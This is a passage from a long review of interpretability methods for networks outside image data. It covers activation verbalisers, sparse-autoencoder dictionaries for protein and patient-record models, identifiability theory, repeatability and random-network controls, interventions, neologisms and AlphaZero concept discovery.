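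Steering is the strongest reply to Šekrst and Geld, because it tests a description against the model's behaviour and not only against the reconstructor. They answer that the edited description may act on the model much as a written instruction would, so the reward experiment shows that the activation influences the choice of number but not that it contains a belief about rewards. This objection seems right, though it applies to nearly every intervention in this field. The steering results are still useful evidence that the themes are real for a reader who wants to know roughly what a model represents.

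Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study with small added classifiers that help keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. New verbalisers then described those facts correctly in the artificial setting. In a small pretrained language model, they were right only 44 to 46% of the time, although a probe could read the facts reliably. Because the facts must be chosen in advance, the remedy gives up the open-ended discovery that made the autoencoder attractive.

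### Models that do not write

In Anthropic's design, the verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, so that model must already be able to write text. A copy of a protein model can produce only amino acids, and a copy of FlatASCEND only medical codes.

A separate language model could write the explanations if something translated the activations for it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains an adapter, a small network that converts another model's activations into input that a language model can take in place of words. The adapter first learns to help the language model reproduce the text that produced the activations, and then both learn to answer questions about that text. When Qwen3-4B was given the activations of Llama 3.1 8B in this way, its answers overlapped with the correct ones nearly as much as Llama's did when it was given its own activations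 (0.274 against 0.286 on a scale from 0 to 1).

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reuses the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder unchanged and trains only the adapters. A classifier trained to recognise nine kinds of behaviour from the autoencoder's usual descriptions was 95.3% accurate on those descriptions and 84.9 to 94.4% accurate on descriptions of other models' activations.

The models explained in both papers are language models, but adapters can be used with other networks too. Systems that discuss photographs already use similar ones to pass an image network's activations to a language model. The difficulty is finding text to train on. A language model's activations come with the passage that produced them, but for a protein, someone would have to supply a written description of what it does, and the adapter might learn to express only what such descriptions usually cover. False details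 would also be harder to catch, because few people can read a protein sequence.

### An outside judge for protein features

The older approach avoids the problem because a language model can describe a protein feature from the proteins that activate it, without reading any activations. The model needs the proteins' names and known properties to do this well. Simon and Zou described some of InterPLM's features this way, and Yeo and colleagues did the same for clinical features, using the names of the variables. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), a group of GPT-5 agents has described all 16,384 dictionary entries for the protein model ESMC, including 2,984 that they assigned to binding sites for small molecules. Checking which of these descriptions are true is harder than generating them.

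Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish whether a feature's examples share any pattern from whether a description of that pattern is correct. A single score usually combines the two. Boltz-1 predicts protein structures and, like Boltz-2, learned from laboratory-determined structures. Jedryszek and Crook studied a dictionary of 2,048 entries from a middle layer.

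In a test for a shared pattern, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw five stretches of protein, each 33 amino acids long, with some amino acids highlighted. In four of them, the highlights marked where the entry was active. The fifth was an intruder from elsewhere, and the model had to pick it out without seeing any description. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. An entry passed if the model found the intruder in at least half the trials, and 17 of 141 entries did.

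A much simpler rule that considered only the highlighted amino acids did just as well. It chose the stretch whose mix differed most from the others. The rule was right in 36.3% of all trials and the language model in 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 entries also passed with the rule. The language model did no better than guessing in the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the genuine examples. Its instructions to consider the type of amino acid before anything more complex probably made this worse. So the test mainly found entries that respond to one type of amino acid, and gave little evidence that the model could recognise a binding site or any other function.

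The descriptions did better. In a separate step, the same language model wrote one sentence about each entry, such as "fires on zinc-coordination residues", meaning amino acids that hold a zinc atom in place. Jedryszek and Crook split each sentence into a claim about the type of amino acid and a claim about its surroundings. The first claim was right for all 17 entries, as expected, since the highlights were visible. They tested the second by comparing the entry's active positions with other amino acids of the same type, and it was supported for 11 of the 16 entries where it could be tested.

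The most precise entry responds to histidine in a three-letter pattern found in enzymes called kinases. It responded to 9 of the 23 examples in the data and was 114 times as common there as among histidines in general. Another entry was described as marking proline "at structural boundaries", but the prolines it responded to were no more likely to be at boundaries than prolines in general. That description would have passed without the comparison among amino acids of the same type. The language model had access to database notes about some of the proteins when it wrote the descriptions, but removing those proteins from the test changed none of the verdicts.

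Jedryszek and Crook also show how the "bank" problem arises with proteins. Ten of the 17 entries respond to their amino acid only in particular surroundings. For these ten, Jedryszek and Crook scored a description that names only the amino acid. The median simulation score was 0.08 on random stretches of protein, but 0.47 on the usual mixture of strongest examples and random stretches, far above the average of 0.15 for GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons.

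A feature's score can depend as much on the judge's setup as on the feature itself. In an early version, Jedryszek and Crook limited their language model judge to 16 tokens for its answer, and it scored 17% on 20 entries known to respond to a single amino acid. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without those known cases, they could easily have concluded that Boltz-1's features have no recognisable pattern.

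## Whether a feature belongs to the network or to the method that found it

FlatASCEND, the model of patient histories, has a dictionary entry that responds to three kinds of drug used to sedate patients on ventilators. The network may represent sedation, but hospitals often give these drugs together, so a method that only groups events that occur together might find the same entry in the raw records. The top-k rule could also have merged three separate features, since one active entry uses less of the limit than three. The list of drugs would look equally sensible in all three cases.

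Unlike a nonsensical image, a faulty feature of such data rarely looks wrong, so researchers need tests that don't depend on appearance.

### Different factors, same data

One mathematical test is whether the model is identifiable, meaning that enough data would leave only one possible answer, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the features. Suppose that several independent factors, such as an object's position and colour, produce a set of pictures. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that infinitely many other sets of factors have the same distribution and produce exactly the same data, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones. A method that receives only the data therefore can't determine which factors are the real ones.

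Two factors are enough to show why. Let z₁ be the severity of a patient's infection and z₂ the damage to their kidneys, and suppose both are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2}{2}\right)$$

which depends only on the distance from the point (0, 0). Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

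Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the density has the same form, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A patient with z = (1, 1) has u = (0, 1.41), which means the patient has two moderate problems in the first description and a single, more severe one in the second. Any laboratory result that can be calculated from z₁ and z₂ can also be calculated from u₁ and u₂, so no amount of patient data would show which description is right.

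*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains that if the data are weighted sums of independent factors, those factors are generally unique. The important exception is Gaussian factors. Two uniform factors, for example, fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one factor forces the other towards zero, so the rotated factors are no longer independent. But deep networks are not limited to weighted sums. A nonlinear function can stretch each uniform factor into a Gaussian, rotate the pair and squeeze the results back into uniform factors. These new factors fill the square evenly, so they are also independent. Uniform factors are therefore not unique either when nonlinear functions are allowed.

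Further assumptions can restore uniqueness, such as assuming that the factors develop independently over time. Suppose infection has a correlation of 0.5 with its value the day before, and kidney damage has a correlation of 0.9. Today's u₁ then has a correlation of −0.2 with tomorrow's u₂, which violates the assumption and rules out the rotated pair. If both factors changed at the same rate, this correlation would be zero and the ambiguity would remain.

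*Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) describes time as a special case of side information, an observed variable that affects how the factors are distributed. In a hospital, the variable could be the ward or the season. It must take many values, and *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) points out that these can be hard to obtain.

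Sparsity can replace side information. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves uniqueness by assuming, roughly, that each factor affects only some of the measured variables, in a pattern that distinguishes the factors. The 2023 paper notes that such guarantees fail if there are more measured variables than factors or if some factors depend on one another, and tries to extend them to these cases. Hospital records probably have both problems, since one illness can affect dozens of measurements and cause another illness.

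Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 autoencoders, using six methods on seven sets of images with known factors. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels.

The theorem is about recovering the causes of the data. It implies that finding a neuron for infection in a network trained without labels is not by itself evidence that infection is a separate cause in patients. Researchers can still describe a particular trained network, because its neurons have definite activations.

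### When a dictionary has only one solution

Sparse autoencoders assume a different kind of sparsity, in which each list of activations is the sum of a few directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that only one efficient dictionary fits if this is exactly true, the directions are distinct enough, and the features occur in enough combinations. Any smaller dictionary that fits equally well must use at least twice as many active entries on some inputs. The proof assumes that the network has such features, so it can't establish that they exist.

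*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that even a fixed dictionary can leave the feature activations undetermined. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The network's activation list (2, 1) is 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, but it is also 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both versions reconstruct the list perfectly with two entries, so a top-k rule with k = 2 doesn't favor either. Two autoencoders with identical dictionaries could therefore assign different features to the same patient's record. Nelson and colleagues show that the problem nearly disappears if the reconstruction is good, the features occur in varied combinations and the entries that are active together point in sufficiently different directions.

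### Training the dictionary again

An easier test is to train a dictionary several times and see which entries recur. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on the language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired each entry with one from the other dictionary, and called it shared if its encoder weights and its direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

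By this definition, the dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries of 131,000 entries for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run. Many of these unshared entries had good descriptions, so a reader could not have identified them by how sensible they looked. Low recurrence is therefore not peculiar to medical data such as FlatASCEND's, where 21% of the layer 6 dictionary entries appeared in all three runs.

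In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the training 96 times on GPT-2 to measure how often each dictionary entry reappears. They call an entry stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a match, and unstable if at most 5% do. The table compares dictionaries of 16,384 entries.

| Sparsity rule | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
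|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The choice of rule affects which entries a researcher can find again. The L1 penalty gives more repeatable entries, but it needs 91 of them to reconstruct the activations about as well as the top-k rule does with 32.

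Unstable entries also matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable entries and groups of unstable entries four times as large, since unstable entries are active less often. Removing the stable entries did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. More training reduced the share of unstable entries, but only to about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Together, the unstable entries occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise. The rotation example suggests that when several features lie in the same plane, each run may produce different axes for that plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a plane. Those 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 returned in nearly every run. In such a case, it makes more sense to interpret the plane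 than any single entry.

### Is there one right dictionary?

Dictionaries of different sizes disagree in a similar way. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information. Leask and colleagues also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a first. The second autoencoder divided an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

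The need for sparsity can explain such combinations. A network might represent three colours and three shapes as six features. A dictionary with six entries would use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary could have an entry for each of the nine combinations and describe the blue square with a single entry. A larger dictionary may thus be further from the network's features, although it describes every input with fewer entries.

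Peng and colleagues report more hopeful results. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers. At least one of these models had been further trained on selected datasets. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Broad features that disappeared as the dictionary grew sometimes returned when it grew further. They did not disappear when the smaller dictionaries could use more active entries, which suggests that too strict a limit on active entries may cause much of the splitting.

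These results conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues find a common core of frequent features, while Leask and colleagues show that individual entries may have parts, even within such a core. The two teams also studied different kinds of model. Researchers cannot use either result to recognise the correct size for a new network.

A good score on other measures doesn't guarantee repeatability. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the large run, but only 2% of the entries matched under a strict criterion. At 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

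Repeatability does seem to indicate accuracy in tests where the true features are known. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on artificial activations created from known directions. Methods whose dictionaries agreed more from run to run also recovered more of the true directions (correlation 0.90). The paper's own method replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best activations on each input. It recovered the true features almost perfectly and also gave more consistent dictionaries on real vision and language models.

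But these artificial data really were sparse sums of directions, and a method can also repeat the same error. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, always gives the same answer on the same data. Yet when Peng and colleagues changed the data, at most 15% of the directions it found had a match, compared with 26 to 59% for sparse dictionaries. An "animals" entry that always omits dogs could likewise return in every run, because the same penalty would favour it each time.

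### Random networks and random dictionaries

If a method finds equally readable features in trained and untrained networks, readability is poor evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A language model described a sample of 100 entries from each dictionary and tested the descriptions by fuzzing.

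In many settings, especially with larger models, the trained and random networks got similar scores. Their reconstruction scores were often similar too. The descriptions did little better than chance only in a further control, which replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word appeared. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, which is apparently enough to produce entries with accurate descriptions.

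Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that text may already consist of sparse features in superposition, which a random network may preserve. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature values, most of them zero, and D holds the features' directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same features in different directions. The second is that a random network may create or strengthen sparse structure. Small experiments gave some support to both, and the team doesn't claim to know which matters more.

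In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few. The average scores did not show this difference. Simon and Zou found a similar pattern when they compared a protein model with a random-weights control. In a patient-record model, an entry for normal sodium is therefore weaker evidence of learning than an entry that combines several codes.

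Random networks may yield meaningful-looking features more easily from text than from other data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They point out that a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept need not be rare. Medical codes resemble words in this respect, so random networks are likely to be a demanding control for patient records too.

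This control is more informative when combined with repeated training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although the entries could still have high description scores.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and made parts of the dictionary random instead. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 when single entries had to identify a known concept. However, the version that matched trained dictionaries on interpretability was only partly random. Training could move its directions away from their random starting points until the cosine similarity between the two fell to 0.8. A direction that has moved this far can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature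 perpendicular to its starting point, whereas a random direction in this network would typically have about 0.02. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust small differences in these scores.

If a feature outperforms a random control, it results at least partly from training. The comparison doesn't show that the feature's label is accurate or that the network uses the feature.

### Removing, adding and swapping

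Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature's activation and observing the output. In the table, h is the network's list of activations, d is the entry's direction, f is the entry's activation on the current input, and f′ is its activation on another input.

| Intervention | New activations | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | h − f·d | The output depended on this part of the activations |
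| Adding | h + α·d | A push of strength α in this direction can alter the output |
| Swapping | h + (f′ − f)·d | Part of the difference between the two inputs passes through this direction |

If removing a feature has no effect, the network may still use it, because other features may carry the same information. An effect can also be misleading, because the intervention may create activations that no real input produces.

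Suppose one neuron tracks infection and another tracks fever, and in all the training data both are 0 or both are 1. A later neuron computes ReLU(fever − infection − 0.5), which is 0 for every patient. If a researcher sets the infection neuron to 0 for a patient who has both, the later neuron's activation rises to 0.5 and may change the predicted risk. The experiment has then found an effect of a neuron that is never active in normal use. Swapping in the infection value of a healthy patient creates the same combination, which never occurs in the training data, even though 0 is a normal value for infection by itself. Researchers can reduce this problem by making small changes, comparing them with equally large changes in random directions, and checking that unrelated outputs stay the same.

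A dictionary can pass even a careful test without having found the network's own units. Korznikov and colleagues used a test in which an edit must change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes. Dictionaries with random parts scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72. A likely reason is that a large dictionary contains so many directions that some combination of them can produce the required edit.

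### New inputs and simpler methods

The inputs that activate a feature don't show which similar inputs fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. They didn't give the model a written description of the feature, so that a poor description could not be mistaken for a poor feature.

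One study tested entries from a dictionary of about a million entries for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 entries with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. People compared the new texts with the originals and rated 79% of those that failed to activate the entry as indistinguishable, close to the 83% for those that did, so the failures seem to be genuine.

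About 94% of these readable entries responded to more than half of the new texts. But Tian and colleagues had excluded nearly four-fifths of the original sample because those entries were rare or did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. An entry that passes this test responds consistently to a kind of input, but that consistency could still come from the data or the dictionary rather than the network.

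Comparing a dictionary with a probe tests whether the dictionary is worth using. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which dictionaries did poorly at practical tasks. FlatASCEND's dictionary entries also predicted death less well than its raw activations when the classifier received only data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. A probe is usually the better place to start when labels exist for the thing to be detected, while a dictionary is more useful when nobody knows yet what to look for.

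### When a feature need not be unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the network uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Two dictionaries can both be useful even if they divide the same network into different features.

This reply is convincing if the feature only has to suggest an idea that researchers can test in another way. Goodfire's researchers were led to fragment length by their dictionary, but their final Alzheimer's model used direct measurements of the fragments, so how well it predicts does not depend on whether another dictionary would have contained the same entries. Uniqueness also matters little for an alarm based on one fixed entry, if the alarm has been tested on labelled cases like those it will be used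 on.

The reply is not enough to support claims about everything a network represents. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features could help verify that a model will never lie. If a third of the entries appear in only one run out of nine, a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it. A hospital would face the same problem if it wanted to confirm that a model ignores a patient's race.

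Features used as scientific measurements must also be repeatable. Suppose a team reports that one entry in a patient-record dictionary predicts survival. Another team that trains its own dictionary may have no such entry to test, and a team that trains many dictionaries could report only the one with the strongest result. Publishing the dictionary would let others check the association on new patients. To claim that the network itself represents the feature, the team would also need to find it in independently trained dictionaries and show that it is absent from a random network.

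## What a general method for non-image features would require

To explain a network's features, researchers usually divide the network into parts, such as neurons or dictionary entries, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call these steps decomposition, description and validation in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A good description should predict how the network behaves, but Sharkey and colleagues say researchers have often treated untested proposals as conclusions.

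### Eight requirements

Outside image data, all three steps have failed in ways that suggest what a general method should do:

1. Work on any type of input, without labels. Activation maximisation can't change a diagnosis code in small steps, and concept bottleneck models usually need concept labels for every training example.
2. Find units that recur. Most of the layer 6 dictionary entries for FlatASCEND, the model of patient histories, did not reappear in every training run.
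3. Keep graded quantities as well as yes-or-no events. FlatASCEND's entries predicted outpatients' length of stay much worse than the raw activations did.
4. Respect time, missing values and column structure. Activation maximisation can otherwise produce impossible records, such as one with a high potassium value that nobody measured.
5. Give an account that a domain expert can check. The clinicians who rated labels from the Temporal Island autoencoder often disagreed, and the test did not require them to predict anything.
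6. Predict activations on new data and the effects of interventions. Removing FlatASCEND's entries for a high INR had no measurable effect on how the model linked the INR to warfarin.
7. Beat random networks and simple baselines. Heap and colleagues often found similar description scores for trained and random language models, and plain code counts sometimes predicted death better than FlatASCEND's entries.
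8. Report a feature that has no existing name. Many of the most influential entries in Geneformer matched nothing in the biological databases.

### How existing methods score

In the table, "yes" means a method meets the requirement by design or has met it in tests outside image data. "Partly" means it does so only in some tests or versions. A dash means the method explains units but relies on another method to find them. The scores are rough judgements, because researchers have tested the methods on different networks and tasks.

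| Requirement | Preferred inputs | Probes | Concept vectors | Dictionaries | Neurons | Verbal descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any input type, no labels | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Units that recur | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| Graded quantities | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Time, missing values, columns | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
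| Expert can check | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Predicts activations and interventions | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Beats random networks and baselines | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Features without a name | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

Probes do well on several rows because the researcher chooses the concept in advance, which also prevents probes from finding a feature nobody has named. Dictionaries and neurons can contain such a feature, but someone still has to recognise it. Preferred inputs can show it without a name, which helps only if a reader can see what those inputs have in common.

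Concept vectors and dictionaries score "partly" on time and columns because of specialized versions, such as Mincu and colleagues' time windows and the Temporal Island autoencoder. No method scores "yes" on predicting activations and interventions, the most direct test of whether an explanation is faithful.

### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words, or neologisms, to understand AI systems. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts may exist only in machines, and even a concept that seems shared may differ in detail. One of their examples is the sentiment neuron, whose label encourages readers to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new name would make readers more likely to look for differences.

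The new words would have to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to reuse. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" conveys little because it applies to almost everything. Hewitt and colleagues think that a complete account of a network's calculations would similarly be too detailed, and that testing only its outputs is too general.

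According to the paper, a longer description may always be able to replace a new word, but it would be awkward to describe a house in full each time instead of saying "house". People also combine short words into new ones, such as "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words would be useful, but it doesn't establish the suggestion in the paper's title that existing words could never express a machine's concept.

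Hewitt and colleagues also answer the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts without help. They argue that systems which outperform people are more likely to move further from human concepts, since people by definition do not yet know how to do what those systems do.

They also tested the idea on Gemma, a language model. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses. With one such new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

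Variety is a human concept, though, and so is length, the subject of another experiment. Only one of the three new words was meant to capture a concept of the model's own. The researchers trained it on answers that Gemma had rated highly or poorly. Gemma's average rating was then 3.8 out of 5 for answers requested to be "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 for those requested to be "extremely not" good. The difference is modest, and the experiment doesn't show which qualities Gemma rates highly.

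In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain such words. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. They then asked the model what each word meant and put its explanation into the prompt in place of the word. A correct explanation should change the model's behaviour in the same way as the word.

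On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the target behaviour. The model's own long descriptions closed 83%, and the best single synonym it offered closed 39%. For these concepts, then, a long description in ordinary English worked nearly as well as a new word. But the researchers chose concepts that English can already express, so the result provides little evidence about concepts it can't.

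Two of the cases show how such a test can mislead. In one, a new word made the model use "like" far more often. The word closed the whole gap, but the model's description of it closed only 32%, even though the concept is easy to put into English. A model's failure to describe a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept has no name. In the other case, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini. An explanation can therefore correctly predict an intervention's effect and still mean nothing to a human reader.

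*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that current models rarely extend their vocabulary on their own and get most of their concepts from the training data. If so, a model trained on human writing may have few concepts that people lack. This inference is weaker for networks trained on cell data or hospital records, because those data contain patterns nobody has named.

Researchers can also use the idea of nameless concepts to excuse a failed method. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a finding that people could not distinguish explanations of a trained network from explanations of an untrained one. They suggest that the explanations may be the same, or that existing measures can't express the machine's concepts. The second suggestion would protect any method from criticism. Anyone who claims to have found a nameless feature should therefore show that it is absent from an untrained network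 and that it predicts something.

### Teaching grandmasters without naming the concept

Chess offers a way to test such a claim. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games or labels. It did learn from winning and losing, so this is not self-supervised training in the usual sense. Researchers used probes to find many human chess concepts in the network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for concepts that human players lack (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

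They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, the team compared the continuation it chose with worse ones that it had rejected, and looked for a vector v that solves

$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

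Here z_t⁺ is the list of activations t moves into the chosen continuation, z_t⁻ is the same for a rejected one, and T is the number of moves considered. The concept vector should therefore point towards something that the chosen continuation has more of. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries keeps it simple. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version also needs a minimum margin or a fixed length. The method needs no labelled examples because it uses AlphaZero's choices between continuations instead.

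The team then checked whether another network could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. A control version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

A further filter kept only vectors that were easier to reconstruct from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing it is evidence that a concept is new relative to the sampled games, though it can't show that no player has ever had the idea.

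Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
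| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterwards. Their results improved on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached at once. The pawn's new position weakens the opposing king enough to justify giving up the queen later. The individual ideas were familiar, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who had moved the bishop straight to the final square. Schut and colleagues describe the concept only roughly and warn that their description may not capture all of it.

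The experiment is small, and the improvement may have other causes. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. The control network was trained on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, but no comparison group of players studied such solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts.

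An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes one concept that a grandmaster apparently did not learn, which involved giving up material for more space. It also reports that moving AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a theme made it solve more puzzles on that theme. These vectors represented themes humans already knew, so the result supports the method rather than the new concepts.

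The study shows how someone could report a feature that has no name. Experts study inputs that illustrate the feature and then predict what happens with new ones. This would be harder with patient records. A network that only predicts the next event in a record does not choose between plans, so researchers would need another source of contrasting examples. Chess players can also trust AlphaZero's moves because it plays better than they do, but a doctor who learned to predict a network's feature might only have learned when the hospital orders blood tests.

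### Dictionaries for unknown concepts

Dictionaries are a more general way to generate candidates. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones, and that this explains why published results seem to conflict.

Most of the disappointing results come from tasks in which someone names the concept at the start. Peng and colleagues cite a study that used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used dictionary entries did no better than those that used the model's raw activations. In another study, asking a language model to include a concept in its answer worked better than increasing the activation of a dictionary entry. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction of the activations can't contain more information about the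 input than the original activations.

The successes come from tasks whose goal is to identify a concept. For example, researchers who wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines trained a dictionary on numerical representations of the headlines. They then selected the entries that predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without a dictionary, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

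An unreliable dictionary entry does less harm in this kind of work because researchers can test the resulting hypothesis without the dictionary. Once they have used an entry to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, for example, they can label the headlines for surprise and test it that way. Goodfire's use of fragment length to detect Alzheimer's followed the same pattern.

"Unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have named the relevant concept beforehand. The concept itself may be familiar, as surprise is. Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in ordinary language, and an interpretable feature as one that indicates whether a single concept is present. Their approach therefore leaves out features that nobody can describe, and fits graded quantities poorly. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider tasks with known concepts more important,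 and that newer dictionaries are improving at those tasks.

### Four proposals

There are at least four views of how to build a more general method. One is to use the same kind of decomposition for every network and correct its mistakes through experiments run by experts or AI systems. Sharkey and colleagues call this reverse engineering, and say dictionaries are currently its most popular tool. The most serious objection is that nobody has a sound theory of what the right parts are, and that a dictionary's entries depend on its training data. For example, dictionaries trained on general text usually lack a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. Sharkey and colleagues reply that imperfect concepts can still be useful if researchers test them. That is true of the entries a dictionary contains, but testing them won't reveal a missing one.

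Others design the dictionary to fit the data, as in the Temporal Island autoencoder, so that its entries resemble the patterns doctors already look for. The main objection is that the patterns may come from the dictionary's design rather than from the network. The best reply is to train the same dictionary on a random network for comparison, but researchers would have to do this each time.

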